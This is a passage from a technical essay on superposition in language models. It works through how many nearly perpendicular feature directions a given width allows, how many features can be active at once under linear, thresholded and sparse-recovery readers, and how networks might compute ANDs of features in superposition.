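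### Whether careful placement does better

The same post claims that there is "essentially nothing to gain" from arranging the directions cleverly, and credits its mathematics to the language model Claude Opus 4.6. In the post's argument, each direction has a cap on the surface of the sphere, and counting how many caps fit gives √(2 ln N / d) as the smallest possible worst overlap. This matches the nearest-neighbour figure for random directions, so the post concludes that random placement is already close to the best.

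Choosing N directions one at a time can guarantee that no two overlap by more than about √(2 ln N / d), but better arrangements may exist. They do when N is at most d, because the directions can then all be perpendicular. They also exist for d = 8,192 and N = 16,384, where the 8,192 coordinate axes can be combined with 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. (Such a set exists because 8,192 is a power of two.) No two of these 16,384 directions overlap by more than 1/√d, or about 0.011. Among the same number of random directions, each typically overlaps its nearest neighbour by about 0.049, and the worst pair overlaps by about 0.069.

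A construction from coding theory extends the advantage to much larger numbers. It divides 7,921 of the coordinates into 89 blocks of 89. Each polynomial p of degree 4 or less, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 88, defines a vector of length 1. In block j, the vector has 1/√89 at the position given by p(j) modulo 89 and zeros everywhere else. The overlap of two such vectors is the number of blocks in which their polynomials agree, divided by 89. Because 89 is prime, two different polynomials agree in at most four blocks, so the overlap is at most 4/89, or 0.045. There are 89⁵ of these polynomials, which makes 5.6 billion directions with overlaps below 0.05, compared with the 170 that the union bound guaranteed.

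The three rows below come from polynomials of degree up to 2, 4 and 6. The figures for random directions come from the formulas above, with d = 8,192.

| Number of directions | Random: nearest neighbour | Random: worst pair | Polynomials: worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 705,000 | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| 5.6 billion | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 44 trillion | 0.088 | 0.124 | 0.067 |

If the aim is to reduce the largest overlaps, the post's claim is wrong for every number of features that anyone has proposed for a language model. The gain shrinks as N grows, and at around 10²⁰ directions this construction does no better than a random set with its worst members removed. When N grows exponentially with the width, no known arrangement does much better than such a random set, though nobody has proved that one can't exist.

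The claim holds for the average squared overlap when N is much larger than d. This average is 1/d for random directions, and its smallest possible value, which follows from the sum of squared overlaps behind the Welch bound, is (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). With a million features and a width of 8,192, the two differ by only 0.8%. Guo and colleagues used the smallest value for the noise in their predictions. When many independent features are active, the variance of the interference depends on the average squared overlap, so careful placement would do little to reduce it. Careful placement would mainly separate the few pairs of features that a random arrangement happens to put close together.

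### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma adds

Discussions of superposition usually credit the exponential number of directions to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984. Elhage and colleagues refer to it, and Levine describes the result as a consequence of it. The lemma itself is about distances. Take any N points in a space with any number of dimensions, and choose a tolerance δ between 0 and 1. If

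d > 8 ln N / δ²,

then some linear map takes the points into d dimensions and multiplies the squared distance between any two of them by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The required width depends on the logarithm of the number of points, and the dimension of the original space doesn't matter.

Feature directions can be obtained by applying this to N perpendicular vectors of length 1 in an N-dimensional space, together with the origin. The distances from the origin fix the vectors' lengths, and the distances between their tips then fix the angles. Luisto finds that after the map no two vectors overlap by more than 2δ/(1 − δ). For a fixed tolerance, the number of vectors can grow exponentially with d, which is the result Elhage and colleagues needed.

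The lemma guarantees very few directions at realistic widths because it preserves the distances in any set of points, which is much harder than finding some directions that are nearly perpendicular. With δ = 1/6, which permits overlaps of up to 0.4, Luisto found that it guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions. For overlaps of at most 0.1 in 8,192 dimensions, it guarantees 9, while the union bound guarantees 8 × 10⁸. The constant in the condition also varies between textbooks, from 8 to 200 in the versions Luisto lists.

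The lemma sets no upper limit on the number of features. It also does not show that training will find a suitable map, although the standard proof uses a random projection, so good maps are at least common. Its guarantee covers only the original points. When several features are active, the stream holds the sum of their directions, which is a new point. To cover every sum of k features out of N, the original points would have to include all those sums, and the required width would then grow with k as well.

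### Directions that are separate in pairs but not in sums

The main objection to counting nearly perpendicular directions is that limiting the overlap of each pair doesn't guarantee that a model can read a sum of many directions.

The sum of 100 perpendicular unit directions, divided by 10, is a direction w that has length 1 and overlaps each of the others by exactly 0.1. The set of 101 therefore meets the condition for ε = 0.1. If the first 100 features are all active with strength 1, the stream holds 10w. It would hold the same if only the feature for w were active, with strength 10, so no method of reading the stream, linear or otherwise, can distinguish the two cases. Elhage and colleagues also noted, more generally, that several different sets of features can account for one activation if features are less sparse than the arrangement allows for.

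When features are read with a dot product, the guarantee fails at a much smaller number of active features. If every overlap is at most ε and k features are active with strength 1, the false reading for an absent feature can be as large as kε. With ε = 0.1 and a tolerated error of η = 0.5, the pairwise limit alone therefore guarantees correct readings of absent features only when at most five features are active at once, even though 8 × 10⁸ directions exist at that overlap. Random directions usually do much better, because positive and negative overlaps largely cancel.

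That cancellation fails when an input makes the overlaps add up. Elhage and colleagues changed the inputs to their toy networks by at most a tenth of the average input length, choosing the changes that would do the most damage. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

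Levine therefore treats the existence of the directions and the recovery of their sums separately. Recovery requires a stronger condition, called restricted isometry. The map from feature strengths to activations must roughly preserve the length of every combination of features, up to a limited number of features. The 101 directions above violate this condition once the limit reaches 101, because the sum of the first 100 minus 10w is zero.

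The toy networks also represented far fewer features than the geometry allows. If pairwise overlap were the only limit, doubling the width should square the number of features. Elhage and colleagues found that it only doubled the number their networks learned, as long as many more features were available. This is likely because each feature was active on a fixed share of the inputs, so a network that represented twice as many features had twice as many active at once. In the larger networks of Guo and colleagues, the width at which every feature received a direction was roughly proportional to k ln(N/k), where k is the number of active features and N is the total number. This width grows nearly in proportion to k, but only logarithmically with N.

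## The view that the limit is on how many features are active at once

How many features a given width can hold depends on how they are read. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single number, x = f₁ − f₂, and each has strength 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When p is small, a ReLU reads both almost perfectly, but the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance.

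The linear readout does badly because both features contribute equally to the variance of x, and no fixed multiple of x can separate the two contributions. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + x/2. With p = 0.01, this gives 0.51 when only the first feature is present, 0.01 when neither is, and −0.49 when only the second is. ReLU(x) gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0 in these cases, and fails only when both features are present, which happens on one input in 10,000.

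The alternative is to store one feature exactly and drop the other. At p = 0.01, dropping a feature gives an expected squared error of 0.01, while sharing the dimension and reading with a ReLU gives 0.0002 for both features together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses the term "non-linear superposition" for features like these, which some nonlinear method can recover to a stated accuracy but no linear method can. A model may therefore represent a feature that a linear readout fails to find.

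The ReLU works as long as the two features are never active together, so whether it works depends on k, the number of features active at once. The third view of width extends this to large spaces. According to this view, width mainly limits k, and the total number of features, N, matters much less because only its logarithm appears in the formulas.

### Writing features linearly and reading them linearly

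Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, so a feature exists whether or not a model represents it. The first claim is that the model writes features linearly. Each feature has a writing vector wᵢ, of any length, and the stream is the sum

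x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N.

The second claim is that a later layer can read features linearly. Each feature then also has a reading vector rᵢ, and one dot product recovers its strength to within the tolerated error:

|rᵢ · x − fᵢ| < η.

Elhage and colleagues treated the two claims as going together, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Garg and colleagues kept the assumption that features are written linearly, but asked how much width each way of reading them requires.

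Their standard of success is strict. The error must stay below η for all N features on every input with at most k active features, whatever their strengths between −1 and 1, even for the worst combination of features. The standard is more lenient than the squared error behind the fixed-budget view in one respect, because small false readings don't count as failures, however many there are.

### Why a width of order k² log N is enough

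The proof that a certain width is enough uses the nearly perpendicular directions from the previous section, with each feature written and read along the same direction. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε, the interference from k active features stays below kε, so setting ε = η/k keeps every error below η.

The union bound for random directions guarantees N directions with overlaps below ε when d = 4 ln N / ε². Substituting η/k for ε gives

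d = 4k² ln N / η².

The required width grows with k² because doubling the number of active features requires halving the overlaps, which takes four times the width. For fixed k and η, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d.

With d = 8,192, N = 1 million and η = 0.5, the formula certifies only six active features, partly because random directions are a poor choice when the worst pair matters. The polynomial construction from the previous section certifies 20. With 81 blocks of 101 coordinates and polynomials of degree up to 2, it gives 1.03 million directions with overlaps of at most 2/81, or about 0.025. This type of argument can never certify more than 45 active features, because the Welch bound implies that the largest overlap among a million directions is at least 0.011. As Shi and colleagues point out, that is a limit on the argument, and a reader might handle more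 active features than pairwise overlaps can prove.

### Why nearly k² is also necessary

To show that no cleverer linear scheme avoids the k², Garg and colleagues had to cover every choice of writing and reading vectors. They proved that d must be at least of order

(k² / log k) × log(N/k),

which nearly matches the width that is enough.

The proof uses an N × N table whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢ · wⱼ, the amount that feature j adds to the reading of feature i when feature j is active with strength 1. The diagonal entries must all be close to 1. The table's rank is at most d, because the vectors rᵢ and wⱼ each have d components.

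In 2003, Noga Alon published a proof that an N × N matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries below ε in magnitude has rank at least of order log N / (ε² log(1/ε)). So if d is too small, at least one off-diagonal entry must exceed η/k in magnitude.

A single entry above η/k may produce an error only slightly above η/k, so a contradiction requires k features that all disturb the same reading in the same direction. Garg and colleagues found them by applying Alon's theorem to every group of N/(4k + 1) features, which shows that each group contains a pair with an entry above η/k. If each feature is a point and a line joins the two members of every such pair, Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks, gives the minimum number of lines needed for every group of that size to contain one. That minimum is high enough that some row of the table must have at least 2k large entries,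 at least k of which have the same sign. An input that activates k features with same-sign entries, each with strength 1, pushes the reading of an absent feature beyond η.

The theorem has an unspecified constant, so it gives no number for a width of 8,192. It also holds only when k is small compared with N. At N = 1 million and η just under 0.5, the condition allows k up to 36. Some condition like this is unavoidable, because a width of N is always enough, however many features are active.

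### What an offset and a ReLU add

Neurons add an offset to a dot product and then apply a nonlinear function, so Garg and colleagues also considered yes/no features and a reader that only has to tell present from absent, with a separate threshold for each feature. The same lower bound applies to this reader and to any reader that adds an offset to a dot product and then applies an increasing function, because such a function never reverses the order of its inputs. If some text without the feature gives a higher dot product than some text with it, no offset or ReLU can put them in the right order.

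The ReLU made a large difference in the two-feature example because the dot product, x, already separated the cases. There, x equals 1 when only the first feature is present and is 0 or less otherwise, so removing the negative readings greatly reduces the average squared error. The ReLU can't create such a gap if the dot product hasn't already produced one.

An offset can still change the limit by a constant factor. The overlaps in the polynomial construction are never negative, so with 40 active yes/no features, the readout is at least 1 for a present feature and at most 80/81 for an absent one. A threshold between these values separates the two cases on every input. The worst-case limit for these directions is therefore 40 active features with a suitable threshold, compared with 20 when the readout must estimate strengths to within 0.5.

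Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They studied the reader from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which has an offset and a ReLU. For directions that meet the Welch bound exactly, they found the maximum number, k, of yes/no features that can be active at once in the worst case. When N is much larger than d, this maximum is about √d / 2, or 45 at a width of 8,192, if such a set of directions exists at that size. For random directions, they proved that a k of order √(d / log N) is safe. In both cases, doubling the permitted k requires about four times the width.

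### Different directions for writing and reading

The condition for low interference concerns the products rᵢ · wⱼ and doesn't directly restrict the overlaps among the writing vectors. In an extreme example from Garg and colleagues, the model writes feature i along cᵢ + 3a and reads it along cᵢ + 3b, where the N + 2 directions c₁, …, c_N, a and b are all nearly perpendicular to each other.

All the writing vectors now share a large component along a, so any two of them have an overlap of about 0.9. The reading vectors overlap just as much because they share a component along b. A feature's own writing and reading vectors have an overlap of only 0.1. The readings still work because a and b are nearly perpendicular, so the shared components contribute almost nothing to rᵢ · wⱼ. Their contribution is exactly zero if a and b each have a separate dimension reserved for them, which requires only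 two extra dimensions.

The example depends on long vectors. Garg and colleagues proved that if all writing and reading vectors have lengths close to 1 and the tolerated error is small, a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly perpendicular. If the vectors can be longer, writing directions can overlap heavily without heavy interference. Sparse autoencoders also learn two vectors for each latent, one to detect it and one to rebuild the activation from it. Researchers have been unsure which is the feature's true direction. In this framework a feature has both, and they can differ.

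### What changes when only typical inputs matter

The k² comes from inputs on which all the interference has the same sign. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels. With random directions, each active feature of strength 1 typically changes another feature's reading by about 1/√d, and k of them change it by about √(k/d) in total.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a guarantee. For random directions and strengths of at most 1, the chance that the interference in one reading reaches η is at most 2 exp(−dη²/(2k)). Adding up these chances for all N features and requiring the total to be no more than δ gives

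d ≥ (2k/η²) ln(2N/δ).

The required width is now proportional to k instead of k². With d = 8,192, N = 1 million, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the condition allows 53 active features. With a billion features it still allows 39.

The two guarantees do not conflict, because they cover different sets of active features. Vompa's applies to one set, fixed before anyone draws the directions, and gives a probability of at least 99% that all N readings will be accurate. There are about 10²⁴⁸ possible sets of 53 features out of a million. On average, at most 1% of them produce an error of η or more in any reading, but that is still an enormous number of sets. The typical interference for a set of 53 active features is 0.08, but an opponent who knows the directions could choose 53 that raise the reading of an absent feature to about 2.4. Garg and colleagues require the reader to cope with that set too.

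Even the 99% guarantee is strict, because a single bad reading among a million counts as a failure. The guarantee no longer holds with 100 active features of strength 1, but a normal approximation suggests that only about six of the million readings would be off by more than 0.5, which a model might tolerate.

Vompa checked the theory with simulations of up to 4,096 random directions in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. When failures were rare, a normal approximation of the interference predicted their frequency closely. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a similar result for the reader with an offset and a ReLU. They showed that an average of up to order d / log N features can be active at once if each feature is active independently and the directions are spread evenly.

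The limit could be much lower in a real model. The figure of 53 assumes that the stream contains nothing except the N features. Vompa's full theorem reserves part of the tolerated error, η, for noise. If half of η goes to noise, the number of features that can be active at once falls from 53 to 13.

The other condition concerns unequal strengths. The proof depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so weak features add little interference, but they are hard to read when strong features are active. For example, telling a feature of strength 0.2 from an absent one requires η = 0.1, and the condition then allows only two active features of strength 1.

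The most doubtful assumption is that the signs of the overlaps are unrelated to which features occur together. Trained networks may arrange their directions to suit the data. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy networks that this can help, because features that never occur together can overlap harmlessly. Related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may also point in similar directions and strengthen each other's readings. Vompa notes that this is less useful for an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". A model that must handle such combinations needs low interference even between features that rarely occur together.

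### What sparse optimisation can recover

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the list is zero. Its best-known method, basis pursuit, considers every list of strengths that would produce the observed x and chooses the one with the smallest total size:

minimise |f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_N|, subject to f₁v₁ + … + f_N v_N = x.

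Minimising this total favours lists with few active features. In the earlier example of 101 directions, the stream 10w could come from 100 features with strength 1 or from a single feature with strength 10. Basis pursuit returns the single feature, because its total is 10 instead of 100. That answer would be wrong if the 100 features had produced the stream, so the method's guarantees also need a limit on k.

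In 2006, Candès, Romberg and Tao, and independently Donoho, showed that a width of order k log(N/k) is enough for exact recovery if the directions are suitable. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives this order from the fact that the difference between two lists with k active features each has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the map from strengths to activations roughly preserves the length of every such difference, two different lists can't produce the same x. Random directions achieve this when the width is of order 2k log(N/(2k)). The textbook also shows that an efficient method can find the right list at a width of the same order.

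The constants vary with the guarantee. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) gives a condition with an explicit failure probability for one fixed list of strengths. At a width of 8,192 with a million features and a 1% chance of failure, it allows 198 active features. The condition in *Compressed Sensing with Prior Information* (2014) is

d ≥ 2k ln(N/k) + 7k/5 + 1,

which allows 492, with a success probability that is high but not stated as a number. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, proved a guarantee that covers all lists at once. It needs d ≥ 11.7k(1.5 + ln(N/k)), and so allows 62.

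*Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009) describes a threshold value of k for large problems, below which basis pursuit almost always recovers the list and above which it almost always fails. The threshold is higher if strengths can be assumed to be nonnegative, as with features that are either absent or present to some degree.

### One width with different readers and guarantees

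The table applies these results to a width of 8,192. The dot-product rows allow an error of up to 0.5, while sparse optimisation recovers the strengths exactly. All the figures assume a stream without noise.

| Reader | Inputs on which it must succeed | Active features, N = 1 million | Active features, N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, random directions | every set of k features | 6 | 4 |
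| Dot product, polynomial directions | every set of k features | 20 | 11 |
| Dot product, random directions | a set fixed in advance, 99% of the time | 53 | 39 |
| Sparse optimisation, random directions | every set of k features | 62 | 37 |
| Sparse optimisation, random directions | a list fixed in advance, 99% of the time | 198 | 146 |

These numbers are proven lower bounds, so the true limits may be higher. Some bounds are looser than others, so the ratios between rows are only rough. In every row, however, a thousandfold increase in N reduces k by less than half.

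Doubling the width to 16,384 would double the typical-case limit of 53 active features, but it would multiply the worst-case limit of 6 by only about 1.4. The gap between the two limits therefore grows as models get wider.

A small reduction in k, however, allows vastly more features. The figures below come from solving Vompa's condition for N with the same width, η and δ.

| Active features k | Features N that the condition allows |
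|---|---|
| 20 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 30 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 40 | 7 × 10⁸ |
| 53 | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 140 |

The number of features in the last row is far below the 8,192 that could have perpendicular directions, because the condition assumes random directions. When more than about 70 features are active, perpendicular directions guarantee room for more features than random ones do.

The table is the main support for the third view. If a typical token activates 20 or 30 features, N could be far larger than anyone has proposed without interference becoming a problem at this width. If it activates several hundred of similar strength, a linear reader would make many errors even with a million features. Estimates of k for real models come mainly from sparse autoencoders, in which researchers often set the number of active latents themselves.

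### Whether a transformer could decode iteratively

A neuron in the next layer can take a dot product in one step, but basis pursuit has to consider all the features jointly. Sparse optimisation methods such as basis pursuit allow more features to be active at once, but this higher limit is relevant to a language model only if the model can do something similar.

Simpler methods approach the same answer by repeated correction. They estimate each feature's strength by taking the dot product of x with the feature's direction, subtract the estimated features' contributions from x, and use the remainder to correct the estimates. In the French recipe example from the first section, the true strengths are 3 for French and 2 for food, and the first estimates are 3.56 and 2.84. One round of correction changes them to 2.76 and 1.84, and a second round to 3.04 and 2.07. With many more features than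 dimensions, the method must also discard the weakest estimates after each round. This step is nonlinear and relies on few features being active.

A transformer has some of the components that such a procedure needs. It has many layers in sequence, and a layer can subtract a feature's contribution by writing the negative of the feature's direction to the stream. Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can carry out a learned version of iterative decoding. The proof concerns sparse problems given to the model in its input. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that language models decode their own features this way. Vompa calls the connection between this theory and the workings of language models speculative.

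The amount of computation needed is an obstacle to decoding every feature this way. With a million features and a width of 8,192, one round takes about 16 billion multiplications per token. A standard layer with four neurons per dimension has about 800 million weights and uses each once per token, so one round would take as much computation as about 20 layers. The layer also has only 32,768 MLP neurons, too few to hold a separate estimate for each feature. Garg and colleagues similarly point out that, with linear reading, the next layer can compute only as many dot products as it has neurons. A model could still correct the readings of a few important features, or remove a few very strong ones that disturb the rest. Garg and colleagues leave open how much better a slightly more powerful reader, such as a two-layer network, would do than a single dot product.

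Vompa also added iterative decoding to sparse autoencoders, to test it as a tool for researchers. The test used activations from one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents per token. Replacing the activations with the output of an ordinary one-step autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, from a baseline of 1.983. An autoencoder that finds one latent at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next raised the loss by 0.041. A different method, which corrects all the estimates together, raised it by 0.098 after four rounds and by 0.132 after 16.

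Vompa's explanation is that a few latents in the language model are far stronger than the rest, and that subtracting them first makes the weaker ones easier to read. This suggests that one-step autoencoders miss some of what the stream contains, but it doesn't show that the model's own layers can read what the autoencoders miss.

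## The view that the limit is on computing with features, not storing them

A model has to combine features as well as read them. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to combine a feature for the first name with one for the surname, because neither name alone points to basketball. According to the fourth view, a stream of a few thousand entries has ample room to store features, and the model's capacity to make new features from the stored ones runs out first.

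### Combining features and the growth of errors

Suppose that features are yes/no, with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. A single neuron can then compute whether two of them are both present:

f₁ AND f₂ = ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

If each AND of two features has its own neuron, a layer of width 8,192 with four neurons per dimension can compute 32,768 ANDs. But even 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than there are neurons.

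Interference makes this harder. If each reading can be off by 0.1 and only the first feature is present, the neuron may receive 1.1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.2 when the right answer is 0. If its output then goes into a second AND with another result that is off by 0.2, the error can reach 0.4, and after a third AND it can reach 0.8. The worst-case error doubles with each AND, even before the new results interfere with each other in the stream.

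A network can stop this growth by rounding. The function 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)) gives 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3, so it turns 0.2 into 0 and 1.2 into 1. But this takes two neurons per feature, so a network with more features than neurons has to use the same neurons to round many features.

Rounding also needs a gap between the readings for present and absent features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, therefore require a dot product to recover each strength to within η, as Garg and colleagues do. They argue that a threshold separating present from absent isn't enough. In their example, two numbers a and b lie between −1 and 1, and each feature is present when its number is positive. Their claim that no MLP layer can make the AND of these features separable by a threshold is too strong, because three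 ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of a and b, which is positive exactly when both features are present. However, the smaller number can be arbitrarily close to zero, so even tiny interference can reverse the answer.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

The construction by Hänni and colleagues spreads each AND over many neurons. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 8,192 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with 5% probability. Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has an offset of −1. A neuron then has about 50 inputs and outputs zero unless at least two of them are present.

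Any two features have about 20 neurons in common, and the average output of these neurons gives the AND. If both features are present, each of the 20 outputs at least 1. If only one is present, together with two unrelated features, a shared neuron fires only if it also connects to one of the unrelated features, so the average is typically about 0.1. A cut-off at 0.5 usually gives the right answer, so 8,192 neurons provide about half a million ANDs.

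In the general theorem, each connection has probability log²N/√d, so each pair of features shares about log⁴N neurons. For a fixed k and a large N, a width of order log⁸N/η² is enough to read every AND to within η, whichever k features are present. The theorem concerns extremely large problems. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸N, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

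This version gives each input feature its own coordinate. If the inputs already overlap in the stream, the network needs more width. The paper states this width inconsistently, as N^(2/3) in the abstract and √N in the theorem, ignoring logarithms in both cases.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights already makes all the ANDs readable, with errors of about 1/√d. The vector that reads the AND of two features has a positive entry for each neuron where the features' weights have the same sign, and a negative entry for every other neuron. Reading "in French and about food" from a model's activations therefore does not show that the model uses this combination, or that training produced it.

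### Correcting errors after each layer

Hänni and colleagues chain many layers of ANDs by inserting a correction layer after each one. The correction layer assigns every feature a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. It reads all the features and, for each one present, adds +1 or −1 to that feature's neurons according to their signs. It then rounds each neuron's total to a whole number between −2 and 2, which produces a fresh encoding of the same features.

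Rounding works if each total is off by less than 1/3. With k = 1, a feature's set has √d neurons, so each neuron belongs to the sets of about N/√d features. An absent feature typically has a false reading of about 1/√d. These readings have random signs, so together they shift a neuron's total by about

√(N/√d) × 1/√d = √(N/d^1.5).

The error therefore stays small only if N is well below d^1.5. Several active features can also share a neuron, but this is rarely a problem if k is much smaller than the cube root of d.

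A network of width d that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 gates at each level, using two layers per level. More precisely, the required width is of order N^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of gates per level and k is the maximum number of features active at any level. The result assumes yes/no features and gates with at most two inputs, and it allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs. The paper gives only a sketch of the proof, and Shi and colleagues describe the supporting material as a draft.

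At a width of 8,192, d^1.5 is about 740,000. But with that many features in random directions, the typical error in a neuron's total would be 1, three times the limit of 1/3. Making errors above the limit rare would mean reducing the typical error to 1/12. N would then have to fall to about 5,100, which is fewer than the 8,192 features that could have perpendicular directions. The exponent describes how the construction scales, but doesn't prove that the construction gains anything at current widths.

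The correction layer also replaces the whole vector, whereas a transformer block can only add to the residual stream, so the block would have to add the difference between the clean and noisy versions. Small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small barely affect its output, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence for some form of correction.

### Nearly d² features in a fixed number of layers

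In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) came closer to d² by using much smaller sets of neurons. Their network receives N features in superposition, computes any chosen list of N′ ANDs, and returns the results in superposition.

Each AND on the list gets its own random set of roughly log N′ neurons. Each of its two input features adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and each neuron has an offset of −1. The neurons therefore output 1 if both features are present and 0 if only one is, apart from noise from overlapping sets. A second step averages over each set, writes the results to new random sets and removes the remaining noise with a cut-off.

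This works for features that appear in at most N′^(1/4) of the ANDs, or about 32 when N′ is a million. A feature that appears in many more would write to too many sets. For such features, Adler and Shavit use a method closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, in which each feature uses the same neurons for all its ANDs.

Computing N′ ANDs requires a width d of order √N′ log N′, so N′ can be of order d²/log²d. If the unknown constant were 1, a width of 8,192 would allow between 200,000 and 400,000 ANDs, depending on the base of the logarithm. The output is exact, so errors don't accumulate when several such networks follow one another.

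The main restriction is that at most two input features may be active at once. Adler and Shavit extend the construction to k active features, but the required width grows by a factor of order k2^k log N. With 20 active features, k2^k alone is about 21 million. The construction therefore gives no useful guarantee if real tokens activate dozens of features.

### A limit from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit also proved a limit that applies to every construction. A list of N′ different ANDs can be put in N′! orders, where N′! is the product of all whole numbers up to N′. If a network can produce any of these orders when someone chooses suitable weights, it needs at least N′! different settings of its weights. Weights that take B bits to write down have at most 2^B settings, so

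B ≥ log₂(N′!) ≈ N′ log₂N′ − 1.44N′.

If a network has a fixed number of d × d tables and a fixed number of bits per weight, B is proportional to d², so the network can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features. At d = 8,192 this expression is between 5 and 7 million, but the constant in front of it is unknown. For a single table, the counting formula gives 3.3 million features with one bit per weight and 45 million with 16 bits per weight.

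The limit holds for any activation function and however the network stores its inputs. It also holds, up to a constant factor, if the network is wrong on a fixed share of the test inputs that is less than half. If errors are allowed and the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven requirement is weaker, on the order of N′ bits.

The bound covers a whole family of tasks, and a particular function may need far fewer parameters. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features is one fixed task with a simple rule, so the weights don't have to specify each of the 499,500 ANDs in the earlier example separately. The bound can be stated in terms of width because the number of layers is fixed. Adding layers of the same width adds parameters and raises the limit.

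A simpler calculation, though not a theorem, illustrates how many parameters features could require. In a model of width 8,192, a writing vector and a reading vector together contain 16,384 numbers. If every feature needed its own pair, 70 billion parameters could hold pairs for only about 4 million features, even if they were used for nothing else.

But features can share weights. Suppose a layer has to move 200,000 features from one set of directions to another. The tables of reading and writing vectors contain 3.3 billion numbers, but the layer needs only the product of the two tables, which has d² entries, or 67 million. That is about 336 numbers per feature instead of 16,384. Adler and Shavit use this product to rearrange features, and prove that a cut-off can remove the resulting noise as long as N is at most of order d²/log²d. A feature can also be a combination of others. The sum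 of the directions for "Christmas" and "July" represents "Christmas in July" without any new weights.

Hänni and colleagues informally estimate that a network of width d can store and compute with about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. At a width of 8,192, that would be about 67 million features. They have not proved that deep networks can reach d², but they recommend scaling the size of sparse autoencoder dictionaries with the square of the width.

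### Knowledge per parameter

Experiments on memorisation show roughly how many bits a model can store per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on invented biographies and estimated that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) used random strings, which a model can only memorise, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. At these rates, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold between 140 and 250 billion bits.

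These figures are limits on how much arbitrary information training can put into the weights, including information about which features to compute. Choosing one pair from a million features takes about 39 bits, so a model that used all 140 billion bits to specify ANDs could specify 3.6 billion of them, over 800 times as many as in the calculation with separate vectors. A feature that depends on a long, arbitrary list of words would take many more bits.

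The figures don't set a limit on the number of features in the stream. A rule that takes few bits to describe can generate many features, and one feature can help the model recall many facts. Memorised facts also take up bits that features could use, and neither experiment measured how many bits go to each.

### Why parameters may matter more than width

The way loss scales with parameter count is another argument against assuming that a model can use exponentially many features because it can store them. A transformer with L layers and width d has roughly 12Ld² weights outside its embeddings, so doubling the width and dividing the number of layers by four keeps this total the same. If the number of useful features grew exponentially with width, the wider model could have the square of the number in the narrower one. But Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a transformer's shape has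 little effect on its loss when the number of parameters is fixed.

A stronger version of the argument assumes that two equally good models have learned the same features. The wider model has half as many neurons in total, so it must fit twice as many features per neuron, which requires sparser features. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, which is the same for both models. On this argument, either the two models have learned different features or the usual account of superposition is incomplete.

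The stronger version is not convincing, because the total number of neurons is the wrong measure of storage. The residual stream carries a feature through many layers, so storage depends on the width at each layer, and the wider model has more storage. The weaker version is more plausible, but similar losses could also mean that neither model is close to its storage limit, which would fit the fourth view but not prove it.

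### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

All the constructions so far use weights that researchers chose or drew at random. In an early example with learned weights, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of its inputs. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for each sign. When the inputs were sparse, the network shared neurons between inputs, and some neurons cancelled the errors that others caused.

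The main dispute concerns a later toy model from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025). The model has 50 neurons and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. A residual stream of width 1,000 carries the inputs past the neurons, with each input assigned a fixed random direction. The obvious solution computes 50 of the ReLUs correctly and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this, which suggested that it computed more ReLUs than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues already suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than a solution that used computation in superposition should.

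In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the residual stream. The random directions overlap slightly, so some of each input leaks into the outputs for other inputs. This makes the task equivalent to producing ReLU(x) + Mx without a residual stream, where M is a table of unintended connections between inputs and outputs. The network can lower its loss by fitting Mx, without computing any additional ReLUs.

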